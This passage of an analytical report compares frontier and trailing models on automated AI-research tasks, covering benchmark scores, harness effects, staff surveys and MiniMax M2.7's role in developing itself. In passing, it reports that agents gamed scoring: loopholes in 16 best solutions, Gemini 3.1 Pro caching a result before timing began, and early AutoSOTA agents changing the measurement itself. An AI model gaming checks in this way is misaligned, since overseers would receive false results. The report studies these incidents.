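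Older models already do well at repairing a program from a clear bug report and at reproducing published research. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a paper and tests whether it can rerun the work and confirm the results. AI systems went from about 20% success on it in 2024 to near-perfect scores fifteen months later. This skill is especially useful to a follower, because much of its work is rediscovering what others have found. The improvement supports Davidson's view that AI speeds up copying as well as research. But the test supplies the code and data, which a leader that wants to keep its lead will not publish.

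Only newer models can reliably diagnose an unfamiliar failure in a large system or work for most of a day without help. The same may be true of writing code that other people can build on. Opinion at Anthropic is divided, but many staff think Claude's code was still worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Followers gain each of these abilities later, when the leader's models have already gained others. How much this matters depends on how fast the best models are improving at each kind of work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. It thinks progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. If so, a follower falls behind fastest in coding, where even its older models are already useful, and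 more slowly in research judgement. Anthropic's 50-point rise on open-ended problems is evidence against this, though a model judged whether the work succeeded.

An older model can also match a newer one on a test only because the test has become too easy for both. An older model with a near-perfect score on CORE-Bench can reproduce a paper from its code, but it may still be worse than a newer one at research. METR's staff make a broader point in the title of a November 2026 update on public models, which describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

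### Why a 17-fold better score does not make a lab 17 times faster

Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, 50 of them spent writing and tuning code. An older model that makes the coding three times as fast cuts it to 17 hours and the project to 67. A newer model that makes the coding 52 times as fast cuts it to one hour and the project to 51. Coding is 17 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one, but the whole project is only 1.3 times as fast.

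Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. The table applies this formula to different values of *p*. The multiples of 3 and 52 come from Anthropic's test and are only illustrative, because the test measured how fast the code ran, not how much time the researchers saved.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up with the older model (3 times) | Speed-up with the newer model (52 times) | Pace with the older model, compared with the newer |
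|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 76% |
| 70% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 8.5 | 29% |
| 99% | 2.9 | 34 | 9% |

An older model is therefore a mild handicap while people do half the work, but a severe one when they do hardly any. In the worked calculation, *k* stood for how much each year of progress adds to research speed. For two models eleven months apart, a pace of 76% of the leader's corresponds to a *k* of about 0.3, and a pace of 29% to about 1.3. The symmetry objection is strongest while automation is partial. A follower that keeps up comfortably today could fall behind quickly once AI does nearly everything, even if the gap between its model and the leader's stays the same.

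A newer model may also help by doing work that the older one couldn't do at all, and even modest ability at that work can save nearly as much time as a huge improvement at something the older model could already do. Suppose that in the 100-hour project, the newer model also halves the 25 hours spent finding out why experiments fail. That saves 12.5 hours, compared with the 16 hours saved by raising the coding speedup from three times to 52 times.

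Review, experiments and decisions take up much of the remaining time. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change. In a test on past failures of claude.ai, Anthropic found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The tool reduces the shortage of human reviewers but doesn't end it. Experiments need chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. As for decisions, Anthropic says its staff, helped by AI, now produce far more ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue.

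People also still lead most of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If AI sped up only that part, the lab would be at most 1.35 times as fast, even if AI did that part instantly. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real limit is higher, but it is still far below 17 times.

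### What researchers think they gain

The median estimate in Anthropic's March poll was a fourfold gain in output, but the poll covered only projects that staff would have worked on anyway. It left out extra work such as the 800-odd fixes that Claude made in April. Those fixes cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years. Anthropic suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about possible biases, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

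The poll compared the newest model, Mythos Preview, with no AI, but a follower needs to know how it compares with an older model. Amdahl's law allows a guess at the difference. One Anthropic employee said that models implement, test and evaluate ideas about ten times as fast as before. If that speedup quadrupled total output, these activities must previously have taken up about five-sixths of working time. If an older model made them only three times as fast, output would be 2.25 times the unaided level, or 56% of output with the newer model. The threefold figure is an assumption, but the calculation shows how an older model could preserve a large part of the gain.

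OpenAI's researchers seem to put a lower value on the best agents. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep frontier coding agents. Losing 30% of computing power would make research about 16% slower on Gan's assumption, or about 8% slower on the estimate by the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*. Losing 40% of staff would make it 40% slower if speed were proportional to staff. If these are the most that the researchers would give up, they think losing frontier agents would make their team 8% to 40% slower.

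The estimates of 8% to 40% from OpenAI's researchers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's poll, since someone whose output is four times as high with AI would lose 75% of it without AI. OpenAI's researchers may have imagined going back to slightly older agents, in which case their estimates roughly measure the loss from using an older model. Or they may have imagined having no agents at all, in which case the loss from using an older model would be even smaller. Extra output may also add less to progress than it seems to. All of these explanations favour the follower. But the survey question was hypothetical, the two companies differ, and a researcher's answer about one team may not hold for a whole lab.

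Researchers' use of AI suggests that it is more valuable to them than they say. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By October the figures were $2,400 and $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace in a statistical fit to the company's data. At $2,400 a day, a follower paying list prices would spend about $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days.

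Spending is a poor guide to how much the best model adds, though. OpenAI lists several possible causes of the rise, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in the models' behaviour and harnesses. Median use quadrupled in about two months, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Researchers who don't pay for the models themselves also have little reason to choose a cheaper, older one that would do the job nearly as well.

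### What a direct measurement would take

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies and outsiders to track. Several of them together could show how much a lab would lose by using an older model. The most useful for this purpose is a randomised trial that compares people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. A lab could add a group that works with last year's model and give every group the same harness, time and chips.

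METR's trial compared people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6 on one task, and those with the older model worked at about 55% of the pace of those with the newer one. Chan and colleagues point out that clearly defined work favours AI on its own, while long, ambiguous work favours people and AI together, so a trial would need tasks of both kinds. Results also depend on the participants' skill, and skilled participants are expensive.

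A trial would show how much each model speeds up each kind of task. Calculating the effect on a whole lab with Amdahl's law also requires the share of time that each kind takes up. Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how researchers divide their time. A lab would have to read these records carefully, because tasks that AI has already greatly sped up take up little of the recorded time. With the newer model, the 100-hour project shrinks to 51 hours, only one of which is spent on coding. A manager who saw that 2% might conclude that the choice of coding model hardly matters, but going back to the older model would add 16 hours.

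The lab could then check its estimate against actual progress. One proposed metric is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If a lab needs half as much as a year ago, its methods have become twice as efficient. But a lab may improve faster because it hired more people or bought more chips, so this metric can't isolate the effect of a better research model. To do that, the lab would have to keep some teams on the older model for months while similar teams used the newer one. This would slow down part of its research, and the two groups would have to avoid sharing code and findings, or the teams on the older model would benefit from the newer one.

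Staff surveys would be much cheaper. Chan and colleagues recommend asking about productivity separately for each kind of research task. A lab could also ask the same people how much they would get done with last year's model, and run a small trial to measure how far off their guesses are.

A security restriction at OpenAI provided an unplanned, partial test of how work shifts when the best model becomes harder to use. On August 7, 2026, the company began requiring its Astra model to run only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. But most of this computing power was for training and testing models rather than running the agents that help researchers, and OpenAI did not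 report how much research was lost because of the switch.

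## Open-weight and closed models on the same AI research tasks

Anthropic and OpenAI each test their new models against their own older ones and leave out the open-weight models that many followers would use. In the summer of 2026, two groups of researchers tested open-weight models and closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) on the same 36 research and engineering tasks. A Claude model came first both times, and the best open-weight models did about as well as the closed models from Google and OpenAI. How far the best open-weight models fell behind Claude depended on the kind of task and the harness.

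### How the tasks work

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected its tasks from senior engineers and researchers, who drew on problems from their own work. Each task starts with a program that works but is deliberately poor, and an agent has between two and twelve hours to improve it. The agent can change the program, run it and measure the result as many times as the time limit allows.

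Fifteen of the tasks involve making ordinary software faster, such as a program that sorts 50 million numbers. Ten are puzzles that each depend on a single idea. Seven involve training or running AI models, such as choosing 5,000 training examples out of 50,000. The last four involve graphics chip code for cryptography, compression and 3D scans, written in Nvidia's language CUDA. Labs need the same programming skill to make training cheaper.

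Each agent is scored against an expert's solution, which it never sees. On tasks where the aim is speed, the score is ½ × log(*t*₀/*t*) / log(*t*₀/*t*ₑ), where *t*₀ is the running time of the original program, *t*ₑ that of the expert's and *t* that of the agent's. If the original takes 100 seconds and the expert's version takes 10, an agent whose program takes 10 seconds scores 0.5, and one whose program takes one second scores 1, the maximum. On the model-training tasks, the score rises linearly from 0 for the original's result to 1 for the expert's. A program that gives wrong answers scores 0.

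### The June results

Xu and colleagues tested 17 models three times on each task, all in the same harness. The table gives average scores for six of them. Kimi K2.6 (from Moonshot AI), GLM-5 (from Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek V4 Pro are Chinese open-weight models, and the other three are closed.

| Model | All tasks | Ordinary software | Puzzles | AI models | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
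| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Opus 4.6 scored far above every other model. Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in every category except puzzles, so a follower that downloaded Kimi instead of paying for access to Gemini would have lost little performance, but it would have lost a good deal compared with using Opus. Even on ordinary software, where open-weight models did relatively well, Kimi scored 0.15 lower than Opus. On a task where the expert's version runs ten times as fast as the original, that gap means Kimi's code takes twice as long to run as Opus's.

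Both the open-weight and the closed models did worst on CUDA. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of zero probably doesn't reflect a complete lack of ability, since DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model from the same company, scored 0.24. In nine of its twelve CUDA runs, V4 Pro spent so long reasoning about each action that it took fewer than ten before time ran out. Kimi K2.6 lost all three of its runs on one puzzle in the same way, but none of the closed models did.

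### One task: attention in 18 milliseconds

Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the others. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the simplest method fills a table of nearly 17 million numbers. Flash attention works through the table in small tiles without ever storing all of it. In one AutoLab task, agents have two hours to write flash attention in the programming language C for a single processor core. The original program takes about 750 milliseconds, and the expert's takes 100.

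In its best run, Opus 4.6 changed and measured the code 44 times in about 40 minutes, cutting its running time to 18 milliseconds. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 reached 50 to 80 milliseconds and then stopped improving. Averaged over three runs, Opus 4.6 scored 0.85 and Kimi 0.65, which correspond to code about 31 and 14 times as fast as the original. A follower using Kimi would therefore have had code less than half as fast as the leader's but nearly twice as fast as the expert's.

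Some of the other models failed at managing the work. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time and submitted a version worse than its best. Qwen 3.6 Plus, from Alibaba, found a good solution but discarded it because it wrongly concluded that the solution broke the rules. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, measured its code once and stopped early.

### How much persistence contributes

Xu and colleagues found that, across all the tasks, an agent's final score depended more on how long it kept measuring and revising than on the quality of its first attempt. Opus 4.6 took a median of 57 steps per run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 12. GPT-5.4 often stopped with most of its time left, which may explain why it ranked below all three open-weight models in the table.

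This correlation doesn't prove that persistence raises scores, since a model that keeps finding improvements also has more reason to continue. Xu and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they ran four of the models in two other harnesses on the 25 software and puzzle tasks. One harness was very light, while the other included instructions to optimise aggressively, keep going after the first success and submit only after running out of reasonable ideas.

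Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in the light harness and 0.64 in the persistent one. In the standard harness, it averaged about 0.51 on these tasks and Opus 4.6 about 0.74, so the persistent harness closed more than half of the gap. This gain was also larger than the one from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6, which was only about 0.10 on the same tasks. Two smaller open-weight models gained 0.13 and 0.20 from the persistent harness, while GPT-5.4 lost 0.03.

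Opus 4.6 was not among the four models, so it might have improved too, though it probably had less to gain because it already followed the instructions. The improvement was fairly cheap. An attempt by Kimi cost $2.05 in the persistent harness, compared with $0.40 in the light one.

### The August comparison

In June and July, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models, including newer versions of Claude, GPT, GLM and Kimi, on the same 36 tasks. Each model did every task three times in Claude Code, for a total of 756 runs. Four of the models come from Chinese developers that usually publish their weights. One of these, LongCat-2.0, is from Meituan, where most of the study's researchers work.

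| Model | All tasks | Best of three runs | Ordinary software | Puzzles | AI models | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
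| LongCat-2.0 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Overall, GLM-5.2 scored only about 0.06 below Opus 4.7, the best model, and it scored slightly higher on puzzles. The gap was about 0.05 on ordinary software but 0.14 on both CUDA and the tasks about AI models. Where the expert's version is ten times as fast as the original, a gap of 0.05 means the code takes about 1.3 times as long to run, and a gap of 0.14 means it takes 1.9 times as long. Opus 4.7 therefore had its largest advantage in the work that matters most to an AI lab. However, there were only seven tasks about AI models and four in CUDA, so a few unusual runs could change these figures noticeably.

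GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored 0.68, but in different tables, so the matching scores don't show that GLM-5.2 had caught up. The two models that appear in both tables scored higher in the second study: Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.50 to 0.65, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.50. That study used another harness and asked agents to keep a journal and save each version. An example of its instructions also tells the agent to use all of its time. These changes, perhaps along with different machines, raised scores by at least twice the difference between Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2.

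### Several cheap attempts instead of one expensive one

The weaker models were less consistent, and their best runs came much closer to the leader's. The gap between the first and last models was 0.24 on average scores but only 0.12 on the best of three runs. Because these tasks are scored, a follower can run a weaker model several times and keep the best result.

At list prices and without discounts for repeated input, an average run cost $90 with Opus 4.7, $33 with GLM-5.2, $16.50 with GPT-5.5 and about $4 with LongCat-2.0 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best of three GLM-5.2 runs scored 0.76 on average, at a total cost of about $99, compared with 0.74 for one $90 run of Opus 4.7. The best of three LongCat-2.0 runs scored 0.67, at a total cost of $12.

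Besides the cost of the model, three attempts at a training task take three times as many chip-hours as one, which is hardest for a follower short of chips. The leader can repeat its runs too, but it gains less: the best of three runs was 0.05 above the average for Opus 4.7 and 0.17 above it for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Picking the best of several attempts also fails on work where nobody can easily tell which attempt is best.

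### What a better harness can replace

Li and colleagues also ran three of the models they tested in other harnesses, and changing the harness had a far smaller effect than in June. Kimi K2.7 Code gained 0.055 in Moonshot's harness and 0.046 in the open-source OpenCode. GPT-5.5 gained less than 0.02 in either OpenAI's harness or OpenCode. Opus 4.7 stayed first of the three and Kimi last in every harness.

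The difference is probably because all the August harnesses are mature coding tools, while one of the June harnesses was much simpler. The mature tools report failed commands back to the model, condense long histories and keep task lists. Which harness a follower chooses therefore matters little unless it picks a poor one, which would hurt its results a lot. It can download a good one for free.

More elaborate harnesses don't reliably do better. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of organising automated research, using the closed models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents had up to 100 experiments to reduce one of nine measures of a small language model, such as its size or the memory needed to train it, while keeping its quality above a fixed level. A simple method that changes one program step by step, and keeps each change that helps, came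 second with both models.

AutoScientists, a system in which several agents coordinate their work, came first with Opus 5 but did much worse with GPT-6 Astra. It ran an average of 85 experiments with Opus 5 and only 30 with GPT-6 Astra, so persistence seems to matter for newer models as well. The gap in results also means that a follower can't assume the leader's harness will suit its own model.

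However, a strong model can improve a weaker one's harness. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 watch LongCat-2.0 work on three software tasks and revise LongCat's harness four times. The new harness included instructions to find out what the scoring rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore the best version before finishing. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other software tasks, with no clear gain on other kinds of tasks. A follower would need to rent the stronger model only once and could keep using the harness after losing access to it.

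### What research records can replace

A lab can think of many more changes to a training method than it can test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how well models predict which changes will help without running them. They collected 2,653 experiments, which had taken about 172,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and gave models some of the results to help them predict the rest. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the real order and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

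In one setting, a small language model called OLMo3-100M, Wang and colleagues compared the effect of providing records of earlier experiments with that of using a better model or more reasoning. Thirteen models each ranked 160 changes, with and without records of 320 experiments. The lowest score with records, Mistral-Large-3's 0.64, was higher than the best score without them, Claude Opus 5's 0.62. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its prediction score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89.

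In this setting, a follower with good records and a mediocre model could predict experiments as well as a leader with the best model and no records, but every leader has records. With records, the thirteen models still ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the choice of model still mattered.

The benefit was also smaller when models used the predictions to do research. In a simulated project with 24 experiments, the best improvement Opus 5 found was 15.8% larger with records from the same setting than with no records, and 11.6% larger with records from four other settings. The second figure is more relevant to a follower, which could learn from experiments others published on different models.

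Followers can afford to produce some records themselves. At $3 per chip-hour, the 320 experiments would cost about $17,000. Records of large training runs cost far more, and the leading labs keep theirs secret. Wang and colleagues warn that their method could "concentrate advantages among organizations with large experimental archives". If so, records would strengthen the leader's position, even though they make its model less important.

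A model still has to interpret the records correctly. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon training technique would improve a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped other models. Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made the model worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records.

An agent's notes on its own work can also help. Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from one task and apply them to other tasks of the same kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model, gained the most. Its average rose by 0.09 on 19 tasks, and the number of runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. In one earlier run, it had spent several rounds pursuing a good result that turned out to be luck, because it had tested on only 50 questions. It included a warning about this in its notes. Opus 4.7's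 average hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with notes.

Notes from a different model were less useful than a model's own. LongCat-2.0 did worse with GLM-5.2's notes than with its own, and GLM-5.2 lost its gains when it used LongCat-2.0's. A follower that obtained a leader's notes might therefore have to rework them for its own model.

### What fine-tuning can replace

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of work, can make a small model better at proposing experiments. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) used autoresearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The measure is bits per byte, which is lower when the trained model predicts unseen text better.

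Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on experience from earlier searches. After 80 rounds it had reached 0.9788 bits per byte, compared with 0.9801 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is more than three times as large. The difference of 0.0013 is best treated as a tie, because in small training runs by Wang and colleagues, repeating the same experiment with a different random seed typically changed a similar measure by 0.003 to 0.006.

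Most of the small model's improvement came from requiring it to write out its reasoning before each proposal, which took it from 0.9965 to 0.9825 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then took it to 0.9788. A follower could therefore get most of the gain by changing the instructions. Neither Qwen model is near the frontier, so the result doesn't show that a small fine-tuned model could replace a model like Opus 4.7.

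A better way of choosing experiments made a larger difference. Yu and colleagues added a statistical model that estimates how well each proposal will do and how uncertain that estimate is. With the same coding model, Karpathy's original method stopped improving at about 0.977 after about 255 experiments, while the new one reached 0.934. A longer run of 875 experiments without the statistical model reached about 0.956. The statistical technique is decades old and public, so any follower can use it.

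### Improving on published methods

Followers can also start from published research. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eight specialised agents that takes a paper from a leading AI conference, finds its code and data, gets the code running and then tries to improve the method. The system improved the methods in 105 of 125 papers, by nearly 10% on average, and took about five hours per paper.

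The 84% success rate applies only to papers that were easy to work with. The researchers tried 745 papers and dropped those whose software would not install or whose experiments took more than four chip-hours, which left the 125. The gains ranged from 0.14% to more than 35%. Some of the smaller gains may be due to luck, because the system kept the version that scored best on the paper's own evaluation.

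Early versions of the system often cheated, for example by changing how a result was measured, so the researchers added a supervising agent to enforce a list of forbidden shortcuts. With such checks, a developer that is behind can cheaply get better results from methods that others have published. The leading developer can do the same, both with published methods and with its own unpublished ones.

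### Where even the best models achieve little

On some tasks, it hardly matters which model a developer has because none of them does well. One AutoLab task is to speed up software that serves a language model to many users at once. In June, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all scored 0.00, and Grok 4.20 had the highest average, 0.34. OpenAI's agents are also weak at this kind of work. On a CUDA task from cryptography, GLM-5 had the highest average, only 0.21, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.16.

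New ideas are also rare. *Beyond Final Scores* sorts each model's best solution to each task by type. Claude Opus 4.8 made a first pass, and people checked every solution it marked as new. Only three of the 252 solutions went clearly beyond established approaches, and all three came from open-weight Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0). The largest group, 44%, combined several known techniques. Three cases are too few to show that the Chinese models are more inventive, but there is no sign here that leading developers get more original ideas from their own models.

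Scores on hard tasks can rise quickly. On CUDA tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.38 in June and Opus 4.7 scored 0.62 in the next study, though part of that rise probably came from the new set-up.

### How far the results apply to a real lab

All these tests use small models and short runs. A change that helps a model during ten minutes of training may not help one that trains for months. Chen and colleagues checked a small part of this by giving the findings from their ten-minute experiments to a new search aimed at quality, then training the resulting model for an hour. It reached 0.911 bits per byte, compared with 0.930 for the original program at the same model size. The findings therefore still held with six times the training time, but this is far from the scale of a frontier model.

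The tests also fix the goal and the scoring in advance, so the scores don't reflect whether closed models are better at deciding what to work on. People at the leading labs still choose most of the goals. The scores don't translate directly into a research speed-up either, because they measure how good the result is after a fixed time. In the attention task, the open-weight models stopped improving, so they might not have matched Opus 4.6 however much extra time they had.

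Some scores may be too high. Zhipu presented GLM-5.2 as a model built for long tasks, and it may do better on tasks of this type than in research generally. Agents also exploited loopholes in the scoring in 16 of the 252 best solutions in *Beyond Final Scores*, including eight from GPT-5.5. In a later run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a standard calculation. Instead, it did the calculation during the warm-up and returned the stored answer once timing began.

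Developers on both sides have released newer models since these tests. Even at the time, Opus 4.7 wasn't Anthropic's best model. The company's own researchers had been using Claude Mythos Preview since at least March. GLM-5.2 was only slightly behind Opus 4.7, which any customer could rent, but it was probably further behind the model Anthropic itself was using.

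## MiniMax M2.7 and other followers that use their own models

Benchmarks of short, well-defined tasks can't show how a follower organises automated research from day to day. The fullest public account comes from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that released its model M2.7 on March 18, 2026, and called it "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". An unfinished version of M2.7 built the harness for a research agent, which MiniMax's researchers then used to develop better models. (Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, so M2.7 may owe part of its ability to a leader's model.)

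### The research agent, step by step

The agent works with several research groups. MiniMax describes the routine of one, the reinforcement learning team. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

A researcher first discusses an idea for an experiment with the agent. The agent then reviews the literature, keeps track of the agreed specification, prepares the data, and launches and monitors the experiment. When something looks wrong, it reads the logs, finds and fixes the bug, runs a quick test to check that the basics still work, and submits the fix to the shared codebase. It also analyses the metrics and adjusts settings. MiniMax says this work could previously have required several researchers from different teams.

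People step in for critical decisions and discussions. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes a company diagram that divides the team's work into planning, development, analysis and review, after which the cycle repeats with the next experiment. The agent handles some stages alone and shares others with a researcher. Researchers set the goals and configure the harness, which contains a persistent memory, guardrails, tests and "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular jobs. The model updated its own memory and wrote dozens of the skills.

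Most of this work is engineering and running experiments, the bottom two of the four levels of research that Toner and colleagues distinguish. The agent can help a researcher think through an idea, but the researcher usually comes up with it.

### What the 30% to 50% measures

MiniMax says that M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of this workflow. The figure doesn't cover all the company's research; CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) gives the company's wording as "certain research and development scenarios". MiniMax doesn't explain whether it counted hours, steps or something else.

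If the agent's share of the workflow was measured in working hours, Amdahl's law limits the speedup. Even if the agent did its part instantly, the workflow would go only 1.4 times as fast at a 30% share and twice as fast at 50%. The actual gain was probably smaller, because researchers have to check the agent's work and experiments take as long to run as before.

How long experiments take matters a great deal to a company short of chips. In its December 2026 post on a later model, M4, MiniMax complains of persistent limits on computing power and says that reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30% to 40% of what it uses for research and development. An agent that prepares experiments faster doesn't supply the chips to run them, though it may waste fewer chip-hours on runs that have already failed.

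### A hundred rounds of changes to a harness

In another project, M2.7 worked without people for more than 100 rounds to improve a model's programming performance by changing the harness around it. In each round, M2.7 studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the harness, ran the tests, compared the results and decided whether to keep or undo the change. According to the MiniMax model card, an internal version of M2.7 did this, so the work took place before the model was finished.

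M2.7 found three kinds of improvement. It searched for the best combination of sampling settings, which control how random and repetitive a model's output is. It also wrote more specific instructions for the work and added a check for whether the agent is stuck in a loop. Together, the changes raised performance on MiniMax's internal tests by 30%.

MiniMax reports neither the starting score nor the score on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes. With more than 100 rounds, some changes will have survived because they scored well by chance, and others because they suited those particular tests. Part of the gain might also not have required a language model, since an ordinary automated search can try combinations of sampling settings. The project does show that a follower's model could keep a long cycle of engineering going without help, at least when a test could score every change.

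Changing a harness, unlike training a better successor, leaves the model's parameters as they were. The gain lasts only as long as the model runs in that harness, and it may disappear on other kinds of work. A successor with better parameters keeps its new abilities in every harness, but it is much slower and more expensive to make. M2.7 could test a new instruction by rerunning some programming tasks, whereas testing a new training method means training a model.

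Gains from harness changes may also run out sooner. In tests by Li, Yang and colleagues, switching between mature harnesses changed scores by only a few hundredths. A 30% gain may therefore mean that MiniMax's harness had a lot of room for improvement. But the company's research agent also runs in a harness, which collects feedback and revises its own skills and memory. If those revisions make the agent better at research, they could also speed up work on the next model.

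### The medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite

MLE-Bench Lite consists of 22 machine learning competitions that OpenAI turned into a benchmark. An agent gets the data, trains a model to make predictions and wins a medal if its result would have ranked high enough against the human entrants. MiniMax gave M2.7 a simple harness and three 24-hour runs. After every round, the agent wrote notes for itself and criticised its latest result to decide what to try next.

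M2.7 won medals in 66.6% of its attempts, the same as Gemini 3.1, while GPT-5.4 won them in 71.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 75.7%. M2.7 entered 22 competitions three times each, so it won 44 medals in 66 attempts. If the other models also had three runs, GPT-5.4 won 47 medals and Opus 4.6 won 50, and the six-medal gap between M2.7 and Opus 4.6 could easily be luck.

The medals measure part of what a research agent needs, because each competition involves preparing data, choosing a method, training and checking for errors. But each competition can be run on a single modest graphics chip. A high medal rate is weak evidence of whether M2.7 could find a fault in a training run spread over thousands of chips, and it doesn't measure how much M2.7 sped up MiniMax's own research.

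### How far MiniMax was behind OpenAI

In February 2026, about six weeks before M2.7 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it described in similar terms. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* calls it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

MiniMax's agent did much the same jobs. MiniMax reported that M2.7 also matched GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Pro, a programming benchmark. MiniMax therefore seems to have been at most a few months behind in the kind of work it handed over to AI. The six weeks between the announcements are only a rough guide to the gap, because both companies had used the models internally for some time before release, and a company can announce such a practice long after it begins.

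Neither company published how much its research sped up. MiniMax's figure of 30% to 50% includes work done with a researcher at hand, so it isn't a better result than the 23% of shorter research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help in March. MiniMax also compared M2.7 only with released models, not with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using.

MiniMax at first kept M2.7's weights private, which VentureBeat's *New MiniMax M2.7 proprietary AI model is self-evolving* interpreted as a sign that Chinese start-ups were moving away from open release. MiniMax has since published the weights, so any developer with the necessary chips can run the model that did this work, although the download does not include MiniMax's internal research harness.

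### Putting the gains into the model

Two Chinese projects from the summer of 2026 changed a model's parameters rather than only a harness. They differ in whose model did the research.

The first is *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University. It trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters, to do machine learning engineering. The trained model can write a program from scratch, improve one that works, repair one that fails, or combine two into one. A computer runs each program and scores it against hidden answers.

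The team then turned records of this kind of work into training data. 机器之心's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026), an account by the team on a Chinese technology site, reports 17,245 complete programs and 9,014 single changes. The team was more likely to count a change as a good example if later programs kept it and the final result was good. This removed changes that only happened to precede a high score. The team trained the model on these examples, then on further tasks with rewards for better results.

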